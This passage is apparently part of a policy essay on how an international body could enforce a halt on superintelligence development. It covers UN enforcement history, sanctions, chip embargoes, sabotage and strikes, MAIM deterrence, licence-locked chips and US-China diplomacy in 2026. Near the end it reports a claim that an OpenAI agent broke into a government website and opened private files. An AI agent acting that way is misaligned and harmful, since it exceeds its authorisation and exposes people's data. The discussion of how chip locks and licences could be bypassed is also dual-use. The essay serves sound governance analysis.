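The weakness is that the halt ends by default unless members agree to extend it. If an extension must be unanimous, and two governments are each 80% likely to favour it independently, they will extend the halt only 64% of the time. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a similar weakness, since after a minimum term any one member could end it for all by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934.

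Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the halt continues by default. This is safer, but either government could prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, it might be behind in AI and not want the race to restart. Finke warns that a government is more likely to cheat if it sees no lawful way out, and would let members withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so members could respond if a state outside the treaty started to build one.

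Raising the training limit in steps, as Finke envisions, would make each decision less risky. Inspectors could study models trained with 10^25 FLOP before the body allowed anyone to use 10^26. This helps only if warning signs appear before dangerous abilities do, because nobody knows which step would produce a dangerous model.

For each step, a treaty could require approval from both an independent panel and all the major governments. These vetoes would make a mistaken all-clear less likely for the same reason that vetoes are so damaging when the body needs to act, which is that the chances of each party approving multiply. If the panel had a 10% chance of wrongly approving a step, each of two governments had a 30% chance, and their errors were independent, all three would wrongly approve it less than 1% of the time. The real risk would be higher because they would all rely on the same safety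 research, and if that research was wrong, they would probably all be wrong.

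## Who would enforce the body's decisions

If the owner of a data centre ignored a vote to shut it down, an international AI agency would have to rely on its member states to enforce the decision, unless its founders could build enforcement into the chips. No international agency has its own army. The IAEA has inspectors, cameras and seals, and the UN likewise relies on member states for its peacekeepers, which those states can withdraw.

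### The forces the UN never received

The founders of the UN wanted the Security Council to be able to call on troops. Article 42 of the Charter, in the United Nations' *Chapter VII*, lets the Council take "such action by air, sea, or land forces as may be necessary" once it considers economic measures inadequate. Under Article 43, all members promise to supply armed forces, assistance and rights of passage when the Council calls for them, on terms to be settled in special agreements. Article 45, reproduced in Bruxelles2's *The Charter of the United Nations*, requires members to keep air force units immediately available for urgent joint action. An AI agency would want something similar if it had to destroy a data centre quickly.

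On 30 April 1947 the Military Staff Committee, made up of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members, sent the UN Security Council a report on the planned forces. The report was on the agenda of the Council's *Hundred and Thirty-Ninth Meeting* (1947) that June. The five agreed on 25 of the report's 41 articles but not on the other 16. The United States had in mind about 20 divisions and 3,800 aircraft, and the Soviet Union 12 divisions and 1,200 aircraft. The Soviet Union also wanted all five to contribute equal numbers of troops, ships and aircraft, which would have limited each country's contribution to what the weakest of them could spare. The others wanted contributions of comparable value, so that one country could send more ships and another more soldiers.

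Geib's *The Origins of the Soviet-American Conflict Over United Nations Peacekeeping* treats this debate as one of the main sources of the two countries' later disputes over peacekeeping. Members have never negotiated or signed any of the agreements, according to the United Nations' own history of Article 43. Even with agreements, a permanent member could have vetoed the Council's use of the force against it.

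The Council has instead given permission to states that were already willing to fight. In June 1950 it recommended that members help South Korea resist the North's invasion, which it could do only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. In November 1990 it authorised "all necessary means" to get Iraq out of Kuwait, and an American-led coalition did the fighting. In 2011 it authorised force in Libya, and national air forces again did the fighting.

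Governments may not send troops even when the UN Security Council authorizes a force. In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the Council approved a force of 5,500 peacekeepers. Nineteen governments had promised to keep troops on standby for the UN, and none of them agreed to contribute.

### Cutting off benefits, chips and trade

An international body could impose only the mildest penalty, the loss of benefits, by itself, and only if it had benefits to withhold. A sole developer could refuse a violator access to its models, but a verifier has less to offer. In the MIRI agreement, the main benefit of membership is that other states don't try to stop a member from making and owning AI chips, so those states would have to take that benefit away.

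A few governments could cut off chips and chipmaking machines, because the main suppliers are in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that only two or three factories can probably run the process behind most AI chips. Western governments coordinated a similar embargo during the Cold War, restricting exports of semiconductors and other sensitive goods to the Communist bloc.

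The MIRI agreement is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about AI chips, because chips last only a few years, while a factory could supply a state long after it left the agreement. Members could normally buy chips from each other, but the draft doesn't presume that they could buy the equipment. The Executive Council could also cap the world's yearly chip production so that no member could build up a large stock before leaving.

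An embargo works slowly. A violator with 100,000 chips could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 230 days without buying more. The embargo would stop it from building a bigger cluster, which is useful if superintelligence needs far more than 10^27 FLOP.

The suppliers are also exposed to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. If a war destroyed TSMC's factories, AI development would slow everywhere, but governments would also lose one of their best means of rewarding states that followed the rules.

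Ordinary economic sanctions come from the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto them, or from individual governments. The United States and the European Union can make the strongest threats because so much trade and finance passes through them. The MIRI agreement's Executive Council could order a violator to accept extra monitoring or give up its AI hardware, but it could only "call for" sanctions. Sanctions might take years to work, as they did against Iran.

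### Cyberattacks and air strikes

A few states have intelligence services that could disrupt a well-defended AI project. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while showing operators normal readings. It destroyed about a thousand centrifuges by 2010, but Iran replaced them within months.

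Saboteurs could also corrupt a training run so that the model turned out badly and its developers did not know why. This would kill nobody and might leave the violator unsure whether anyone had attacked. But the saboteurs would struggle to tell whether they had succeeded, and the developers could start again once they found the fault.

More countries have aircraft or missiles that could destroy a data centre, at least in a neighbouring state. A large data centre is an easier target than Iran's enrichment plant inside a mountain, because it gives off so much heat and needs so much power that it is hard to put underground. But bombing the building would not destroy copies of the model elsewhere, and it might start a war.

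### Article XII of the MIRI agreement

Article XII of the MIRI agreement leaves cyberattacks and military strikes to states. A member may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is building superintelligence or is about to start. It may sabotage the project, or seize or bomb its chips. Except in emergencies, it should first try other measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

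The article is meant to keep such attacks narrow. They must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the attack to annex territory or change a government. It must also publish what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. The other members promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression or retaliate against it.

No member has to attack, though. According to MIRI's summary of the agreement, members need not enforce the ban against outsiders and only have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against them. If every government decided a strike was too dangerous, a violator could finish its project and no government would have broken this part of the agreement.

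The limits on attacks are sensible, but they are close to voluntary for the United States and China, the two most powerful members. The Executive Council reviews each attack only afterwards and decides by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself if it bombed a harmless data centre. The attacker may also decide for itself when the threat has ended.

The legal basis is also weak. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may act against an imminent attack, but training an AI model is hard to classify as one. Members would at least have agreed to the rule in advance, but outsiders would not have, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. A strike on an outsider without the Security Council's permission would therefore probably be illegal,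 even if Article XII allowed it.

Most arms treaties leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues argue that a clear threat deters better, and that writing it down lets them set limits on its use. But a government with other reasons to attack a rival could cite the treaty article as justification.

### Deterrence by mutual sabotage

Some researchers think states will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not there is a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project before it could finish it.

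The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither side starts a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, the rival acts before the project succeeds rather than retaliating afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate all the others, possibly even overcoming their nuclear deterrents. Russia, for example, would not rely on an American promise to use such a system peacefully.

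The proposal is to make these threats more predictable. Governments would discuss which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond, starting with minor disruption. They would place data centres far from cities, open them to some outside checks and avoid fortifying them. Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next.

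In its simplest form, MAIM needs no international body, and rival states secure the exit from AI risk themselves. But a body that could check what a data centre was doing would make the arrangement safer. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage will probably come first, then give governments a reason to accept inspections and lead to agreements they can enforce.

### Objections to MAIM and the replies

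Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals cannot see each other's progress clearly enough. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, sabotage a harmless project and start a conflict. A government that counts chips could also make the opposite mistake and miss a rival's better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.

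Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that they would have to watch many laboratories in different places at once. Spying could also cause a crisis, because an agent who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up. If both sides know that an attack might come without warning, each has a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to build superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also say there would be more time. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI agreement, has argued that recursion could take only days or weeks, but they say most projections put it at months or years. They are right that governments would spy on and threaten each other without MAIM. But a policy of sabotage makes false alarms more dangerous, and the inspections that would reduce false alarms need the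 cooperation that MAIM is supposed to bring about.

The threat may also be too weak. Hendrycks and Khoja credit Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, with the point that a state loses about as much by giving up an AI project as by having a rival destroy it. If so, it may as well try. Suppose a government values dominance at $10 trillion, gives itself a 10% chance of finishing before anyone stops it, and stands to lose a $60 billion data centre. The gamble has an expected gain of about $1 trillion. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten something it valued much more than the data centre, which would bring them closer to war.

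Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even against a state that will not give up. That state would have to spend money on defences and might choose a less dangerous line of research. Its refusal to negotiate would also be a warning to everyone else. This is a good case for using sabotage to delay, but delay would not secure the exit. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only that MAIM will prevent a dangerous race for some years, until states have something more stable.

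*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to explain why nuclear deterrence is a poor guide. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the initial cost of attacking. The attack is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than:

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ π

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize has to be worth 910 to justify a strike with a 10% chance of success, but only about 12 to justify one with a 90% chance. Being able to survive a first strike and hit back therefore makes peace much more stable. The paper assumes that the winner of the race to AGI dominates completely, so the loser cannot retaliate. If the winner loses control of its system, both sides suffer the consequences.

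Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not rely on retaliation. That is fair, but rivals would then have to act early, when the evidence was weakest. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country could get so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could turn a small lead into a very large one.

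Governments that believe a rival is about to dominate them may take extreme risks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that America's adversaries could accept the risk of nuclear escalation to protect their sovereignty. This makes a threat of sabotage easier to believe and more dangerous to carry out.

Hidden sites are a more practical problem, because nobody can sabotage a data centre they have not found. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists how quickly states could build covert data centres as an important open question for any system based on sabotage. The biggest sites would be hard to conceal, but a carefully hidden cluster of 10,000 chips might escape notice.

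Two proposals from RAND researchers might make an AI race less likely to turn violent by reducing the temptation to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. But resilient data centres would be harder to shut down if their owners broke a treaty, so states that wanted a halt would need to keep the large sites open to inspectors and fairly easy to disable.

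### Sabotage under joint control

The multi-sovereign deterrence proposal is meant to keep the threat of MAIM but put most of it under joint control. The international body in charge of most frontier computing could withdraw its most advanced models from a member for a minor violation, all its advanced models for a serious one, and general computing power in the worst cases.

The member states could act without the body if it failed or became the problem. The large minority that could impose a pause could also carry it out by switching off data centres remotely. In an extreme case, a single state could bomb a site, and the sites would be in remote places to limit deaths. Small countries would have a real share in enforcement, which they would not have under MAIM.

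Cutting off access to the body's computers would work best after nearly every government had joined, because a government that kept its own data centres would not care much about losing that access. Members could switch off its machines only if the chips had built-in off-switches. Otherwise they would again have to threaten missile strikes. According to the proposal itself, if Russia feared American dominance, it might fire conventional missiles at AI sites and, if that failed, use nuclear weapons on a limited scale.

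### Chips that need a new licence

Chips that stop working without regular permission could enforce a decision without troops. Scher and colleagues suggest two versions as possible additions to their agreement. In one, the United States and China install kill switches in each other's large clusters. In the other, every new AI chip has a lock that needs continuing approval from several parties. A licensing system could work like this:

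1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and a secure component that can recognise the signatures of the licensing governments.
2. The governments sign a digital licence for that chip, which is valid for a set time or a set number of operations.
3. The chip checks the signatures and runs until the licence is used up.
4. If no new licence arrives, the chip stops.

A kill switch works only if it receives a signal, which the owner could try to block by cutting the cable. A licence expires by itself, so the owner would have to break the lock or forge the signatures to get around it.

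The number of signatures a licence needs determines how many governments it takes to stop a chip. If *n* governments hold keys and a licence needs *k* signatures, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it. With two governments and two signatures, either can stop the other's chips. With five governments and three signatures, no single government can stop a chip or keep it running. A rule that let any 6 of 20 members shut down a project would require 15 signatures for each licence.

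The length of the licence matters just as much, because a violator can keep running the chips until it expires. To keep a site with 100,000 chips below 10^24 FLOP, every licence would have to expire within six hours. A one-week licence would allow about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would be safe enough if superintelligence needed 10^27. With short licences, however, a fault in the licensing system could quickly stop lawful services.

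Parts of such a system already exist. Chips can check that their built-in software carries the manufacturer's signature, and Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. But no company is known to sell an AI chip that needs several governments' permission to run. Scher and colleagues say that some of the stronger barriers to withdrawal need only "a little technological investment". That seems optimistic for locks that have to resist a government that holds the chips in its own laboratories, especially as Scher and colleagues also expect secure monitoring mechanisms to take years.

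### Who could seize the keys

If one office held all the keys, the host country's government could send police to take them. It would be safer for each government to keep its own key. A government or hacker would then need 15 keys to license forbidden work under the 15-signature rule. But anyone who held six could block every licence, so a system that makes it hard to permit dangerous training also makes it easier to shut down a large part of the economy.

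The chip's designer might not need the keys to get around the licences. If NVIDIA alone could update the software that checks them, the US government could order it to make American chips ignore the licences or Chinese chips stop working. The licensing governments would therefore need joint control of the updates too, and would have to inspect the designs and the finished chips for hidden ways around the lock. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats this as another open question and says that governments would have to take part in the testing.

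This distrust already affects ordinary chip sales. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over possible backdoors in its H20 chips, and the company replied publicly that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. A joint system would require both countries to accept a kill switch openly. Either country might fear that the other would use the switch at the start of a war, especially if its own army relied on the same chips.

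Scher and colleagues mention the simpler alternative of moving important data centres to third countries that could confiscate them if a member left the agreement. This needs no new technology, but the host countries would have to resist pressure from the departing member. Neither the locks nor relocation would affect chips that a state made and kept for itself.

### Which violators others could stop

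The table shows what others could do to four kinds of violator, assuming the great powers (here the United States, China and Russia) do not act against one another.

| Violator | Loss of benefits and chips | Sanctions | Cyber disruption | Military strikes | Refusal of chip licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state | Strong, if the suppliers agree | Strong, if the large economies join | Several states could do it | Several states could do it | Works if the locks hold |
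| Firm | Its government can block supplies | Its government can impose fines and freeze assets | Rarely needed | Police are enough | Works if the locks hold |
| Ally of a great power | Weak if its protector supplies chips | Its protector can veto UN sanctions and keep trading | Possible, with a risk of retaliation | Possible, with a risk of war with its protector | Weak if its protector supplies unlocked chips |
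| Great power | None | None | None | None | None |

A firm is the easiest actor to stop if its government cooperates, because officials can cut off its electricity. If the government protects it, stopping the firm means stopping a state.

Syria shows how enforcement can go when the target is a great power's ally. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions on Syria for using chemical weapons. After another chemical attack that April, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base, after warning the Russian forces there. The strike on Russia's ally did not start a wider war, but the United States kept it small, and chemical attacks continued.

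The "None" entries for a great power mean that nobody else could do enough to stop it. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle refuse to supply the United States with chips and chipmaking machines, but both rely on Washington for their defence, ASML's machines need American parts, and the United States would keep the chips it already had. A British or Israeli cyberattack might damage an American or Chinese project, but neither country could sustain such attacks against a determined government. A great power able to make its own chips could leave out the locks.

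Another great power has more options. The United States could tighten its restrictions on chips for China and press its allies to do the same. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers of chipmaking equipment need, and in 2025 it showed that it could put pressure on Washington by restricting rare-earth exports. Each could also attack the other's data centres. The institution would therefore have to rely on the United States and China to enforce its decisions. But both have nuclear weapons, so either would probably go no further than export controls and cyberattacks, which could delay a determined rival but might not stop it.

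## Whether the United States and China would stand behind it

An international AI agency would need the power of both the United States and China to enforce its decisions, since nobody else could force either country to obey. Each government would have to believe for decades that it was better off in an agreement than in an AI race.

### The choice between racing and joining

A simple model shows what that judgment depends on. All the numbers in it are invented. Winning the race is worth *W* = 100 to a government, and losing is worth nothing. An agreement that holds is worth *S* = 60, because its members share the benefits and wait longer for them. A catastrophe costs *D* = 1,000. The two choices are then worth:

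racing = (1 − *c*)*pW* − *cD*

joining = (1 − *q* − *k*)*S* − *kD*

Here *p* is the chance of winning, *c* the chance of a catastrophe when racing, *k* the chance of a catastrophe when joining, and *q* the chance that the rival cheats and wins.

| Government | *p* | *c* | *k* | *q* | Racing | Joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader that sees little danger | 80% | 1% | 0.2% | 5% | 69 | 55 |
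| Same leader, perfect inspectors | 80% | 1% | 0.2% | 0% | 69 | 58 |
| Trailing state that sees little danger | 20% | 1% | 0.2% | 5% | 10 | 55 |
| Leader that sees great danger | 80% | 10% | 2% | 5% | −28 | 36 |
| Same leader, poor inspectors | 80% | 10% | 2% | 50% | −28 | 9 |

Whether the leading state joins depends on how likely it thinks racing is to cause a catastrophe. If it puts the risk at 1%, it races even if the inspectors are perfect. At 10%, it joins even if they are poor. If joining always cuts the risk to a fifth, as it does here, the leader switches from racing to joining at about 2.6%. A trailing state has less to give up and joins at both 1% and 10%.

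In the model, losing does no harm, which is unrealistic. If losing had a value of −500, a leader that saw a 1% risk of catastrophe would value joining at 30 and racing at −30, so it would join. But if it thought the rival had more than about a 16% chance of cheating successfully, it would race. Fear of a rival can therefore lead a government to join or reject an agreement, depending on whether it trusts the agreement.

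### The argument that a race defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone with a good reason to race to build superintelligence should also think racing very dangerous. They start from race advocates' own assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

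On those assumptions, rivals would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished, as supporters of MAIM expect. The advantage would be decisive only if AI's abilities grew very quickly, which is when people would be most likely to lose control. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. Even if the government kept control, the few people running the system would probably have more power than a democracy could restrain.

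Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The invented numbers can show the difference for two states with equal chances of winning, if the risk of catastrophe is the same whether one of them races or both do:

| Outcome | Value at 1% risk | Value at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 55 | 36 |
| Only this state races | 89 | −10 |
| Both race | 40 | −55 |
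| Only the rival races | −10 | −100 |

At a 1% risk, the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. At 10%, they face a trust dilemma, in which each wants to hold back if it is confident that the other will, and races only because it fears the other won't. Inspectors can solve the trust dilemma by giving each side that confidence, but the prisoner's dilemma also requires someone to punish cheating.

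The argument works well against people who accept both assumptions, but less well against a government that expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did. Katzke and Futerman say that the dominant view in American politics in 2024 favored keeping a general technological lead, not racing for superintelligence. They are also too optimistic about inspection. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but it would use the same chips and buildings.

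### Washington's position

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He said the country would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", and monitor it through the Department of Justice, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

The next day, the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI that France had convened. Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a co-founder of Hugging Face briefed the council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science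 adviser, opposed a global regulator. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted UN bodies to help countries build their own expertise.

Kratsios is right that the UN lacks technical staff, but governments could change that. A former OECD official makes this point in IPS Journal, arguing that states should first settle an AI body's tasks and then provide the experts and money those tasks require.

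Washington's position also reflects its belief that it is winning. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was ahead of China by at least a year. In 2025, Scher and colleagues put the lead at about six months. In the model, a leader that puts the risk at 1% should race only if it has at least a 66% chance of winning, so overestimating the lead could change the decision.

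### Beijing's position

China says it wants international governance. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in 2023, supported talks within the UN on an institution to govern AI. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. Kazakhstan's president later signed the Call for Control, so a country can support both.

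Under its founding agreement, WAICO aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, which does not require anyone to inspect a data centre or stop a training run. At the conference where he announced the organisation, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He called for AI to stay under human control, but also objected to countries defining national security too broadly in AI, which sounds like a complaint about American chip restrictions.

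At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also called on states to give development and security equal importance. Beijing did not offer in any of these statements to slow its own developers. At the Shanghai conference, the Chinese company Huawei exhibited a new system for training large models.

China may well be more willing than the United States to join an agreement, as the model predicts for a trailing state. But China risks little by supporting global governance as long as the United States is certain to refuse it, and a halt would hold back the leading state most. A request to let foreign inspectors into its own data centres would test China's willingness.

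Neither country signed the Call for Control. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that Britain and France were also missing from the original list, so no permanent member of the Security Council was among the first signatories.

### The dialogue and the Shenzhen meeting

The two governments have been more willing to talk to each other directly. During Xi's September visit, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology. It is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Soon afterwards, Kratsios said that international dialogue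 must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Trump–Xi talks would cover how to evaluate advanced models before release and how to preserve human control. He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

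Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting contains this promise, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The promise also goes only modestly beyond the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

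Trump went further at a press conference on 20 November. He said AI "may be too super", so he and Xi would create "joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new move for him, but he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when talks would start. He had ruled out brakes eight weeks earlier, so his position can change quickly. But he had told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". He seems to want a deal between the two governments, without an agency.

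The competition continued throughout. On 16 November, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. At the press conference, Trump also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, which would rule out the idea of placing them in neutral countries that could shut them down. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins SI wins." He may have meant only markets, but if he meant a decisive military advantage, Katzke and Futerman's argument applies to him.

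Not everyone in Washington shares Trump's position. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But a formal treaty would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate, so persuading the president would not be enough.

### How the superpowers checked each other

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union backed an international inspectorate, but it mainly inspected other countries. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then pressed their allies to join. They also helped enforce the rule against new nuclear states. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa, which had not joined the treaty. The Soviet Union told the United States, several governments pressured South Africa, and it called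 off the test.

The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's weapons directly, without an international institution. A 1972 agreement limiting long-range missiles relied on satellites, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, and for 13 years American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left through its gates. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each a year. These inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

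The IAEA nearly got a role in verifying plutonium from American and Russian nuclear weapons. Between 1996 and 2002, it worked with the two governments on equipment that could confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon without revealing the weapon's design. The method was promising, but the governments never put it into use.

Direct checks on compliance with arms treaties worked best for large objects. American satellites found an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, although Moscow didn't admit the violation until 1989. Biological weapons were much harder to detect. The Soviet Union helped create the 1972 treaty banning them, which has no inspectors, and then built a secret programme employing tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Research on better AI training methods would likewise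 be harder to detect than a large training cluster.

If the United States and China followed this pattern, they would check each other and leave an agency to inspect everyone else. Securing the exit would then depend mainly on the checks between the two countries. The agency would stop other states from catching up, but it would lose much of its value if the agreement between the United States and China collapsed. It might also struggle to attract members. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because the treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons, and an AI treaty with two privileged members would invite the same objection.

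An agency could still help the two powers deal with each other. Washington and Moscow built up their inspections over decades, and took nine years to get from a hotline in 1963 to their first limits on missiles. The United States and China have no comparable history. Beijing has stayed out of nuclear arms talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller, so American inspectors have never counted Chinese warheads. But international inspectors from the OPCW regularly visit Chinese chemical plants. Beijing might therefore find an international team, perhaps with some American members, easier to accept than a purely American one.

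### Leicht's case for waiting until a crisis

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that states will almost certainly not create serious institutions before the danger arrives. The United States can regulate its own companies and needs very little from other countries on AI. American suspicion would defeat any Chinese-led plan. Both countries would also have to reveal secrets about their models to prove they were keeping an agreement.

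Leicht thinks most governments haven't grasped how important AI is. When the United States announced a plan to sort countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, few bargained over their tier. Governments also keep changing their minds about what AI is for. The EU's AI Act began as technical market regulation, but after AI became politically important, leaders reopened earlier compromises and the law almost failed. A global treaty would take longer and run into the same trouble more often.

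Leicht expects leaders to negotiate narrow agreements at emergency summits after a shock. His model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which addressed one danger from one country. He also points to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the race to build warships and the United States had little need for more ships. Reasonable arguments had failed to stop that race. He therefore argues that experts should prepare short, modular proposals that leaders could adopt quickly at an emergency summit.

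Events in 2026 mostly fit this prediction. The incident channel followed the Hugging Face attack and came out of a meeting between two presidents, and it covers one narrow problem. The Call for Control fits less well because 22 leaders asked for a permanent institution to be considered before any catastrophe, though the leaders who mattered most were not among them.

Leicht disagrees with Katzke and Futerman less than it seems. Leicht describes what governments are likely to do, while Katzke and Futerman describe what governments would do if they understood the danger and believed their own arguments for racing. A serious incident could narrow that gap by raising the risk that leaders perceive, which determines the model's result. But waiting for an incident works only if it is bad enough to change minds and mild enough to survive. The first loss of control over a superintelligence might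 not be that mild, and an emergency summit could not build an inspectorate overnight. If Leicht is right about when governments will act, researchers and willing states should do as much of the technical work as possible beforehand.

### What middle powers could do alone

Leicht says middle powers know less about AI than the United States and China, have no leverage over them, and may look as if they only want to catch up. The founders of the Call for Control seem aware of the problem. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN is involved, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hopes the G7 and G20 will take it up. Britain leads the G20 in 2027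 and has promised to put AI at the centre of its presidency, though the United States has asked the group not to govern AI.

Any country can regulate companies that want to sell there. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, wants every government to license AI developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and bar unsafe companies from its market (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch says a treaty would take years, while the EU could enforce its existing laws now. Australia could start without a treaty by having its police investigate the prime minister's claim in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website and opened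 private files.

Such measures could make companies more careful, but they would not stop a training run. A developer shut out of Europe would lose customers there but could keep training in Texas. It might also use its most dangerous model only internally, in which case it would have nothing to license.

Middle powers have some leverage, contrary to what Leicht says. They could withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or the German mirrors inside them, although that would mean defying the United States.

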